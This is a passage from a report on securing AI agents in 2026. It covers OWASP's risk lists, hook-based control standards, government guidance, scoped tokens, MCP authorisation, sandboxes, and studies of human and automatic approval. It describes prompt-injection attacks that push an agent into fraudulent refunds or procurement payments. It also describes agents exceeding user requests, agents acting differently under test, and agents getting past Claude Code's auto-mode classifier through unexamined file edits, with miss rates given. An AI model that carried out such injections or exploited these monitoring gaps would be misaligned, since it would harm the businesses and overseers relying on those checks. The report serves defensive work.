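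OWASP presents the list as a response to real incidents and names examples for six of the ten risks. Four of the examples were researchers' demonstrations: EchoLeak, the GitHub attack that Willison described, an attack on Gemini's memory, and one that made an agent called Auto-GPT run an attacker's code. The Amazon Q attack was real but failed, and the Replit incident is the only example known to have caused damage.

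The evidence has grown since then. OWASP's June 2026 report on agent security links nearly every risk to known vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and breach reports, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. In March 2026, for example, a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models, was online for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The report also includes a maturity framework, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes as a tool to help companies govern their agents properly.

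Along with the ten risks, OWASP introduced the principle of "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The principle goes further than least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, by also limiting what the agent can decide alone. The shop's agent may need the refund tool for every damage claim but could still have to ask a person about any claim over $100.

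### A ranking checked against incidents

In August 2026 OWASP (2026) updated its list of risks for language-model applications and used incident data in the ranking for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter, because the leaders didn't want one unusual year of data to override the practitioners' judgement.

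Prompt injection stayed first because of the vote. On incident data alone, it wouldn't have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says this is because companies fight injection so hard that few successful attacks reach public databases.

Good defences may explain part of the gap, but it's doubtful that they explain most of it, because adaptive attackers got past most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Injections are also hard to detect afterwards, and attackers have had easier options, such as stealing tokens. The data is also limited, because vulnerability databases record flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them.

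The vote and the incident data also differed on misinformation, which means wrong output that a person or program then acts on. For example, the shop's agent might misread $40.00 as $400 and pay the larger amount. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It rose from ninth place to seventh.

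Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, with strong support from the vote and the data. Unbounded consumption, which covers runaway use of paid computing, rose from tenth to sixth. The accounting agent's $50,000 loop fits this category. Invicti notes that OWASP now recommends spending caps and circuit breakers because limits on the number of requests aren't enough.

OWASP's main advice is to design the system around a model so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled, and to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". CaMeL, FIDES and Progent follow the same principle.

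Some practitioners disagree. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an agent also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it differs with every run, and he would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. Quick detection is useful, but it can't recover leaked data or money that has left the account. A company can also cap an agent's refunds without predicting everything the agent might do. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth makes this point in the same article, saying that a model's permissions can be deterministic even though its behaviour is probabilistic.

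### A standard way to stop a tool call

Companies have trouble enforcing such permissions because each agent platform has its own way of letting outside software check or block a tool call. The Agent Control Standard, which the security vendor Zenity helped launch in May 2026, is meant to provide a common method. That September, OWASP (2026) announced that the standard's developers had donated it to the OWASP project.

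OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, which are points where the platform pauses the agent and calls a separate policy program. The program returns "allow", "deny" or "modify". Hooks cover receiving input, calling a tool, storing a memory, running code and starting another agent. According to the standard, the same policy should then work across different agent frameworks.

OWASP's *Supported hooks*, part of its similar Agent Observability Standard, gives examples of the messages. They contain the tool, its arguments, the agent's stated reason and the session. For the malicious ticket, a simplified exchange might look like this:

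```
hook      before a tool call
tool      refund
inputs    order 5512, amount $400
reason    "The new returns procedure requires this refund"
session   ticket 812
answer    deny: the order's price is $40
```

The policy program should get the price from the order record and ignore the agent's reason, which the attacker's text may have influenced. The shop should also be careful with "modify", because if the program reduced the refund to $40 and let it through, the attacker would still be paid.

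A hook also runs after the tool call, before the agent processes the result. The shop could use it to remove another customer's address from a lookup, or to run an injection filter on a ticket.

Other parts of the standard cover records of what an agent did and a live list of its components. A company still has to work out its own policies, such as the rule about the order's price. The standard is also at an early stage. In an early roadmap, the Agent Control Standard project described version 0.1 as a public preview and left an agent that supports "deny" and "modify" until version 3. Microsoft has a separate specification with a similar purpose, the Agent Control Specification, which is also abbreviated ACS.

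### The six agencies' five kinds of risk

OWASP mainly advises on how to secure an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise on when to use one. They are six agencies from five countries, and they published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. They divide the risks into five kinds:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals its credentials and impersonates it.
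- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices during setup, such as checking permissions only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks include exploiting loopholes in a goal, acting differently during tests, and following an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, which let a small fault spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out what caused an action or who is responsible for it.

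These categories describe causes, while many of OWASP's describe attacks or their effects. The fake notice on the shop's ticket would be an agent goal hijack in OWASP's list. With the agencies' categories, the shop would also ask why the agent could open a stranger's record and whether anyone could trace the refund afterwards.

Their procurement scenario, an example of privilege risk, shows how several ordinary decisions can add up to a fraud:

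1. A company lets an agent manage purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
2. The company reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust it without checking.
4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the use of the agent's privileges.
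5. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing permitted things, so no alarm goes off.

The compromised tool was low-risk on its own, so a company that assessed each tool separately might have missed the danger of connecting it to an agent with so much authority. If the payment system had required separate approval for each new supplier or changed contract, the attacker would have needed more than the agent's privileges.

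The structural scenario begins with a small coordination fault, without an attacker. The fault makes several agents keep replanning and handing vague tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread to another agent. A limit on repeated calls could have stopped this before an agent picked the malicious tool.

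In the accountability scenario, several agents together approve an incorrect payment, and the logs are too scattered to show which agent made the mistake.

### What the agencies recommend at each stage

At the design stage, the agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity. Going further than IBM's catalogue, they say the company should keep a registry of its agents, regularly check it against the agents actually running, and deny access to any that aren't listed. Designers should also decide where people can watch, interrupt or approve the agent's work, and how to reverse an action afterwards. In the shop example, the shop needs a way to cancel refunds before it lets the agent issue them.

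During development, the agencies recommend red teaming and testing in a sandbox. They want developers to vary the agent's tools, access and level of autonomy, because an agent that behaves well with one set of tools may not with another. They also suggest running the same prompt several times to find out what the agent can do. They advise developers to permit only approved versions of tools and to prevent agents from changing their own privileges. The wording of tool descriptions also matters, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often.

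The agencies advise companies to deploy an agent with little access and autonomy, then expand or reduce both based on continuing evaluation. An uncertain agent should stop and ask a person. Agents should be isolated from each other and unable to write to their own logs, so that a hijacked agent can't hide what it did. Companies should also decide in advance who is legally accountable for the agent and who owns its risks.

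Once an agent is in use, the agencies want companies to monitor its prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning and privilege changes. Systems should check the agent's authorisation at every request, which would have addressed the second step of the procurement fraud. The people who design or run the system, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If an agent asks to delete logs, a person should review the request first.

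Some of the recommendations are weaker than others. The agencies suggest an instruction hierarchy and injection filters, but adaptive attacks have beaten models trained to rank their instructions and most of the filters tested. They also suggest having several agents approve an action, which could catch random mistakes but is less useful against injection, because the same message may fool all of them even if they run on different models. The agencies do tell companies not to depend on any single control, and for high-stakes actions they require a person's approval as well as the agents' agreement.

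A smaller company may struggle most with the length of the advice. The agencies make dozens of recommendations without ranking them, so trust scores for agents appear alongside least privilege as if they mattered equally. The evidence so far supports starting with least privilege and authorisation at every request.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The strongest argument for this is that companies can't yet measure how often an agent will fail. The agencies say current tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

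Test results support choosing tasks where failures would do little harm, which a company can do even if it doesn't know how likely a failure is. That likelihood is hard to estimate because attack success varies with the test conditions. The attack success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 was about nine times as high in Anthropic's coding test as in the public contest, and Gemini 3.8 Flash became much easier to hijack once attackers could use what they had learned in earlier scenarios.

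A second reason, from the procurement scenario, is that fraud committed under a trusted agent's identity can go unnoticed for a long time, so the losses may keep growing. The agencies also point out that some repetitive work may suit a simpler solution than an agent, and some may not need doing at all.

However, a strict reading would rule out many of the agents that businesses most want, including the shop's. Customer records are sensitive, and refunds move money. A company that deploys such agents can reply that the risk depends mainly on what the agent can do. Suppose the refund tool pays no more than the price of the sender's own order and no more than $2,000 a day in total. If those limits work, the shop can't lose more than $2,000 a day in refunds, even if an attacker deceives the model. It can compare that figure with what it already loses to dishonest customers and employees' mistakes.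 Shazal and Koen take a similar approach to commerce agents.

The agencies are also less strict in the rest of the document. In their conclusion, they advise companies to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents in stages, which implies that some agents will move on to riskier work. They explain how to approve high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any.

The case for wider use is convincing when a company can cap the harm and ideally undo it. Refunds can meet that test, but a leaked order history can't be taken back once someone has read it. The shop should therefore worry more about its lookup and email tools than its refund tool, even though refunds look riskier. Before expanding the agent's role, the shop should make sure the agent can open only the verified sender's record.

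### Singapore's framework and NIST's unfinished overlays

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, companies should choose suitable uses for agents and limit each agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment, but they need not confine agents to low-risk tasks. People should remain accountable and approve significant actions, such as irreversible ones, at checkpoints. The authority warns that reviewers may come to trust an agent too readily, the same problem as OWASP's ninth risk.

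Singapore's framework also covers testing and monitoring throughout the agent's life and gives users some responsibility. Companies should tell users what an agent can do and train employees who work with one. Giving users responsibility is sensible for an internal assistant, but the shop can't expect its customers to guard against mistakes in its refund system.

The United States has so far produced less specific guidance of its own. CAISI asked for public advice in January 2026 and launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open agent protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Forkast reported in September that this work, OWASP's control standard and an effort by the Agentic AI Foundation were moving in a similar direction without formal coordination.

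NIST's planned control overlays could be more useful to a security team. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. For example, the catalogue includes least privilege, and an overlay could explain how to apply it to an agent whose task changes with every request. NIST has proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

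NIST had published neither agent overlay by 20 October 2026, when it last updated *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. It had posted a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. NIST renamed the project, originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Older documents keep their original wording, so it helps to search for the agent overlays under "SI agents" as well as "AI agents".

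### Which duties are binding

OWASP's lists and control standard, the six agencies' guidance, Singapore's framework and IBM's lifecycle are all voluntary, but a company can make any of them binding on a supplier by contract. US federal agencies must use the SP 800-53 catalogue for their own systems, but private companies generally don't have to unless a contract requires it. NIST describes the planned overlays as guidelines.

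The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and companies don't have to follow those rules yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

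The Act classifies a system mainly by its use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that answers product questions probably wouldn't. For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight, which the Agent Control Standard project takes to include the ability to intervene in real time. Companies will also have to manage risks, keep logs and protect the system against attacks.

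The shop still has legal duties in the meantime. If it has customers in the EU, for example, data protection law requires it to secure their personal data appropriately, whether an employee, an ordinary program or an agent accesses it.

### The main frameworks compared

| Framework | Design | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's ADLC | Approved charter, limits on authority, design review | Repeated runs, red-team report, thresholds chosen by the company | Dashboards, alerts and audits |
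| OWASP's agentic list | Narrow tool permissions, tokens tied to one workflow, protected memory, signed components | Regular red teaming, including for supply-chain tampering and rogue behaviour | Logs that record where data came from, and alerts for unexpected tool use |
| Agent Control Standard | Hooks where a policy can stop an action, and a live list of components | Outside its main scope | Standard records of what the agent did |
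| Six-agency guidance | A separate identity for each agent, points of human control, overlapping defences | Sandbox tests and red teaming, with varied tools and autonomy | Prompts, tool calls, reasoning and privilege changes |
| Singapore's framework | Suitable uses, limits on tools and data, human checkpoints | Whether the agent completes tasks, follows policy and uses tools correctly | Gradual rollout with continuous monitoring |
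| NIST's agent overlays | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management and human oversight | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Automatic logs and monitoring after release |

The published frameworks have much in common, especially on limiting an agent's authority and keeping records. But none of them, including IBM's guide, sets a maximum attack success rate or specifies how many attempts a red team should make.

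### No evidence yet that frameworks reduce incidents

Apparently no one has published a study of whether companies that follow any of these frameworks have fewer incidents. IBM reports no security results for its clients, and the six agencies offer no outcome data for their recommendations. OWASP's 7,714 records help show what goes wrong, but they don't include agents that ran without trouble, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them.

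A simple comparison between companies could also mislead. Careful companies may be more likely to adopt a framework and would probably have had fewer incidents anyway. Better monitoring creates the opposite bias, because a company that starts logging its agents' actions will find incidents it used to miss. A large company could run a fairer test by introducing a framework in randomly chosen teams first, then having the same red team attack every team's agents the same number of times. It would also need to measure how many legitimate tasks the agents completed, since a team could improve its security score by making its agents refuse more work.

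## Identity, permissions, sandboxes and human approval in 2026

Researchers and vendors have tested several individual controls that appear in nearly every framework. They have the most data on human approval, and those results are discouraging.

### One login for everything

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the online shop's support agent, stock program and nightly sales report all log in as "shop-bot". The account needs every permission that any of the three needs, so an attacker who hijacks the support agent can also change stock levels. The logs show only that shop-bot issued a refund, not which program did it. If the shop suspects the agent and disables the account, the other two programs stop working too.

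The refund service also can't stop the agent from refunding one customer's order at another customer's request. It receives a valid login with permission to pay refunds, but nothing that identifies the customer the agent is serving.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes how companies are repeating old mistakes with agents. People share their passwords with agents, and developers give agents long-lived keys that often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's login can do whatever the employee can, and the logs don't show which of them acted.

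### A token for one refund

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. For the kettle buyer's refund, this could work as follows:

1. The customer signs in and opens a ticket. The ticket system records her account number, which nothing she types in the message can change.
2. The agent's software proves its own identity to the shop's token service with a cryptographic certificate. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, is one way to issue these.
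3. The token service issues a token for looking up this customer's orders only.
4. When the agent has found the order, the token service reads the price from the order record and issues another token for the refund.

The refund token might contain:

```
agent      support-agent 2.3.0
customer   account 20871
valid at   the refund service only
permits    one refund on order 4471, up to $40
task       ticket 807
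expires    in 5 minutes
```

The agent's software holds the tokens and never puts them in the model's context, so injected text can't get the model to reveal them. Ordinary access tokens often carry only a broad permission such as "issue refunds". NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of the OAuth standard, as a way to make permissions more specific.

When the agent looks up orders for the customer, it should be able to read only what she could read herself. But customers can't issue their own refunds, so the agent's authority to pay them has to come from the shop's rules rather than from the customer. Her identity determines which orders those rules cover.

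With these tokens, the malicious ticket mostly fails. The attacker's lookup token can't open someone else's record, and the refund service rejects a $400 refund on a $40 order, so the attacker can only make a false damage claim.

The refund service has to check more than the token, because circumstances can change after the token service issues it. Staff might refund the order by hand, or the shop might switch off refunds. At every call, the service should check the token's signature, destination and expiry, then look up whether the ticket is still open and the order still unrefunded. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes the same rule for engineering work, with approvals that cover one exact action for a limited time and another authorisation check immediately before the action takes effect. Checking only at start-up would miss every later change, as it did in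 the six agencies' procurement scenario.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage from thefts like the one at Drift, unless the thief also steals the credential used to obtain new tokens. NIST therefore also mentions tokens that work only with a matching cryptographic key. The evidence for these measures comes from engineering reasoning and past incidents. Apparently nobody has compared shared accounts with single-task tokens in an experiment.

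### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, makes authorisation optional. Servers that support it over the web should follow OAuth 2.1, while a server running on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its environment. The web version works like this:

1. The agent's software calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points to its authorisation server, the system that issues its tokens. It should also list the permissions the call needs.
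2. The software opens a browser page where the user signs in and approves the access.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for that MCP server.
4. The software attaches the token to every request, and the server must check that the token is valid and intended for it.
5. If a later call needs more access, the server should refuse it and list the missing permissions. The software can then request a broader token.

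The specification recommends starting with the fewest permissions possible. When the software requests a broader token in step 5, it should also include all the permissions it requested before. This keeps users from losing access they still need, but an agent that works for hours may accumulate every permission it has used. The shop could avoid this by starting a new session, with new tokens, for each ticket.

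An MCP server often sits in front of another system, such as a payment provider. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the token it received and requires a separate token for the other system. This prevents a token meant for one service from working at several. The rule doesn't specify how the new token should identify the original user, and tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) says every company was improvising a solution in May. If the shop's MCP server logged in to the payment provider as shop-bot, users would again share one account, this time at the payment provider.

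Such a server can also become a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on servers that use a single client ID for all their users at an outside service. When a user first approves the server, the browser stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a malicious client with the server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service recognises the ID and the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker receives a code that can be exchanged for access. The protocol therefore requires the server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

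The July 2026 revision of MCP made six changes to authorisation. For example, the agent's software must now check which authorisation server sent a reply. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that all six apply established OAuth practice. A company with a competent identity team therefore already has most of the skills needed to implement them.

### NIST's open questions

In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would cover identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking where their data came from. The candidate standards include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE.

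The concept paper consists mostly of questions, and some have no good answer yet. One is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Another is how to control what an agent reveals by combining data. An employee may be allowed to read each of several files, but an agent's summary of all of them could reveal something the company would not want that employee to know.

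The initial project covers agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the shop with its own support agent, but not with a customer's shopping agent that contacts the shop. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The centre plans to build example systems and publish a practice guide. By November it had released a summary of the comments and was still collecting feedback, according to NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

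### Gateways and approved tools

Companies can enforce many of these rules in a gateway. For each call, the shop's gateway could check the agent's identity, whether the tool is on the approved list, whether the arguments are within limits, and how much the agent has already spent. It could then add the right token, forward the call and log the result. Koch cites GitLab, which applies "allow", "ask" or "deny" rules to its own agents and to outside agents connecting through its MCP server.

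A gateway works only if the agent can't go around it. The shop should block the agent's other network connections and make the refund service reject calls that don't come from the gateway. It must also protect the gateway. Dehghantanha lists tool brokers and sandboxes among the components that would undermine the whole system if compromised. A gateway that holds the tokens for every agent would be as attractive a target as Drift was.

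An approved-tool list should include the exact version of each tool and a hash of its code and description. A company that had pinned LiteLLM to a version it had already tested would not have installed the compromised release of March 2026. But a company that pins a malicious version keeps it, and one that never updates misses security fixes. Pinning also works poorly for a tool on another company's server. The company using the tool can detect a changed description, but the server's owner can change what the tool does without changing its description.

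### What narrower permissions prevent

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) more directly measures the effect of restricting an agent's tools. It tests a system that works much like Progent, with a language model writing the rules and ordinary code checking each call. The rules cover which tools the agent may use, with what arguments and in what order, and each check takes a few millionths of a second.

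Shavit applied the checks to recorded AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Attack success here is the share of attacked runs in which the attack worked and the checks would not have caught it.

| Control | Attack success | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40% had at least one call flagged |
| Tools and arguments, with harmless lookups exempt | 4.3% | 27.6% had a call flagged, including 8.8% with a call blocked outright |
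| AgentDojo's tool filter | 6.5% | No loss |

The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, while the rules about order caused the most false alarms. Exempting lookups of the user's own data did not reduce security at the harmful step, because an attacker still needs the agent to write or send something. Exempting web pages did reduce security, because an agent can leak data in the address it requests. When a reasoning model reviewed the remaining flagged calls, it allowed about a quarter of the legitimate ones and none of the harmful ones.

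These results are evidence that a short tool list helps an easily deceived agent, but they don't show how much it helps a current one. Shavit used recorded runs, so the agent could not try another approach after being blocked, and no attacker adapted to the checks. In a small live test with a current agent, the attacks never succeeded even without the checks, so there were no successful attacks for them to prevent. Shavit works for Silverfort, an identity security company.

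A company can't rely on the model to choose the least powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly picked a tool with more privileges than they needed, especially after a weaker tool had temporarily failed. Prompt instructions helped only a little in that situation. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), crafted attacks got agents to misuse their privileges in an average of 90.55% of cases in one design and 79.05% in another. For example, a shop should give its agent a tool that refunds one order, and withhold the tool that can pay any amount to any account.

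### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox applies limits at a lower level than a gateway. The operating system can stop an agent from writing outside one folder, contacting unapproved network addresses or gaining administrator rights. These limits also apply to any program the agent starts. If a malicious plugin tries to read saved passwords and upload them to an unknown server, a good sandbox blocks both steps.

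A sandbox can't check whether a permitted action is appropriate. The $400 refund is a valid message to an approved address, and the sandbox can't compare the amount with the order's price because it has no access to that price. An approved address can also be too broad, as Mandiant showed when it copied a company's code to its own account on GitHub, which was an approved address.

Isolation also makes agents less useful. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of the test machine, then as an ordinary user, and finally with a short list of network addresses, a mostly read-only file system and no way to gain privileges. Under the strictest limits, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more:

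| Agent's model | Change in tasks completed | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |

Most of the additional failures came from agents that ran out of time or produced wrong solutions. Some failures were unavoidable because seven tasks required something the strictest rules prohibited. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when it lost only administrator rights, and to 53.9% with all the limits in place. Companies should test each restriction separately, because one may cause most of the added failures.

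Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they learned of them only when commands failed. An agent that knew the rules in advance would probably waste less effort. The study measured only the overhead of isolation, not how many attacks it prevented. The argument that sandboxes prevent damage rests mostly on engineering reasoning, but it is strong where the operating system completely blocks access to a file or address.

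### How often people say yes

Many frameworks call for human approval when permissions alone aren't enough to determine whether an action is safe. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they examined plans more carefully than individual commands. Many users also avoided the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks.

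In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 105 of 290 reports of agents harming users' files involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the consequences clear, with some reports involving both. A request to run a setup script, for example, may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the data covers only cases of harm, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

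### Testing the reviewer

To test whether people notice dangerous commands when asked for permission, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

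Testers may care less about a practice environment than about their own files, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells the automatic alternative. Still, 13.6% is so low that people would have to be several times more careful at work for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information helps reviewers. In its example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes it copy detailed invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and tool are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

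Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

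Unsafe approvals were clearly less common when more information was shown. Whether reorganising the information also helps is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Neither of the displays in those two rows did better than the other when the violation depended on several earlier steps.

These volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The main reason is probably that their only job was to review requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous request among many safe ones, which is much closer to how employees use agents.

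The shop can run its own version of this test by adding fake refund requests to its managers' approval queue, some of them on the wrong customer's order, and counting how many the managers reject early and late in a shift. It should also count the legitimate refunds they reject. If managers catch only 10 of 40 bad requests, their approval is a weak safeguard.

### Asking less often

Adding approval requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains that routine requests use up the limited attention reviewers need for dangerous ones. NIST compares this to an attack in which attackers send someone login requests until the person taps "approve". Attackers could do the same through an agent, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

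Companies should therefore require human approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo. The request should make the action's consequences clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action is reversible and letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. A manager asked to approve a $150 refund, for example, should see the order's owner, price and past refunds, taken from the shop's records rather than the agent's explanation. If the agent changes the amount after the manager approves it, the approval should lapse.

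But asking less often isn't enough by itself. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Some controls don't depend on anyone's attention:

- **Spending limits.** An approval threshold of $100 doesn't stop an attacker from requesting fifty refunds of $99. The shop also needs a daily total for each customer and for the agent.
- **Delayed execution.** The shop could hold refunds for a day before paying them. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue, for example for several refunds to one new account.
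- **Reversible actions.** An agent can move a record to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft. It must not also have permission to empty the bin.

The case for these controls comes from engineering reasoning and from incidents such as the accounting agent's $50,000 loop.

### Automatic reviewers

Makers of coding agents now replace many requests for human approval with review by a second model. OpenAI introduced its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven rejections, the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

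Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per decision with their best display. At that rate, a person would need more than six and a half hours to review 720 requests, but under two minutes to review three. This reduction makes it realistic for a person to review the remaining requests carefully.

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code works similarly. Read-only tools and edits to files within the project go ahead without review. A fast classifier checks most other actions, and a slower check with reasoning re-examines anything the classifier flags. The second check reduced false alarms on ordinary work from 8.5% to 0.4%. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

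The share of dangerous actions that these reviewers miss depends heavily on the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| | Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| | Deliberately ambiguous requests, tested independently | 81.0% |
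| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate is based on few actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

The 81.0% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode in spring 2026 with requests that left the scope or risk unclear. More than a third of the agents' changes were edits to project files, which the classifier never examined. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review and reverse them, but agents sometimes used them to achieve the same effect as a dangerous command. Among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The test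 cases were unusually difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, but vague instructions are common enough that the rates are still worrying.

Automatic review also reduced successful injections in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Auto-review lowered the success rate per attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Against the Claude models tested, 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode and none of 720 succeeded with it, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model and did not adapt to either reviewer.

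Data from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose different modes for different work, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says a later version extended this to every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

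A classifier designed like auto mode's would be a poor fit for the shop's refunds. Anthropic hides tool results from auto mode's classifier, including anything the agent has read, to keep injected text away from it. A classifier built this way would receive a request to refund $400 but not the order record with the $40 price. The refund service can compare the two amounts with one line of ordinary code.

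## Monitoring agents, and agents that exceed their instructions, 2026

Some harmful actions will get past every permission check, sandbox and reviewer. A company then has to notice them, stop the agent and repair the damage, which it can do only if it recorded enough of what the agent did while it was working.

### What to record

Suppose the online shop had launched its support agent without a cap on refunds, and an accountant later finds a $400 refund on a $40 order. The payment log shows only that the agent paid it. To work out why, an investigator needs six kinds of record:

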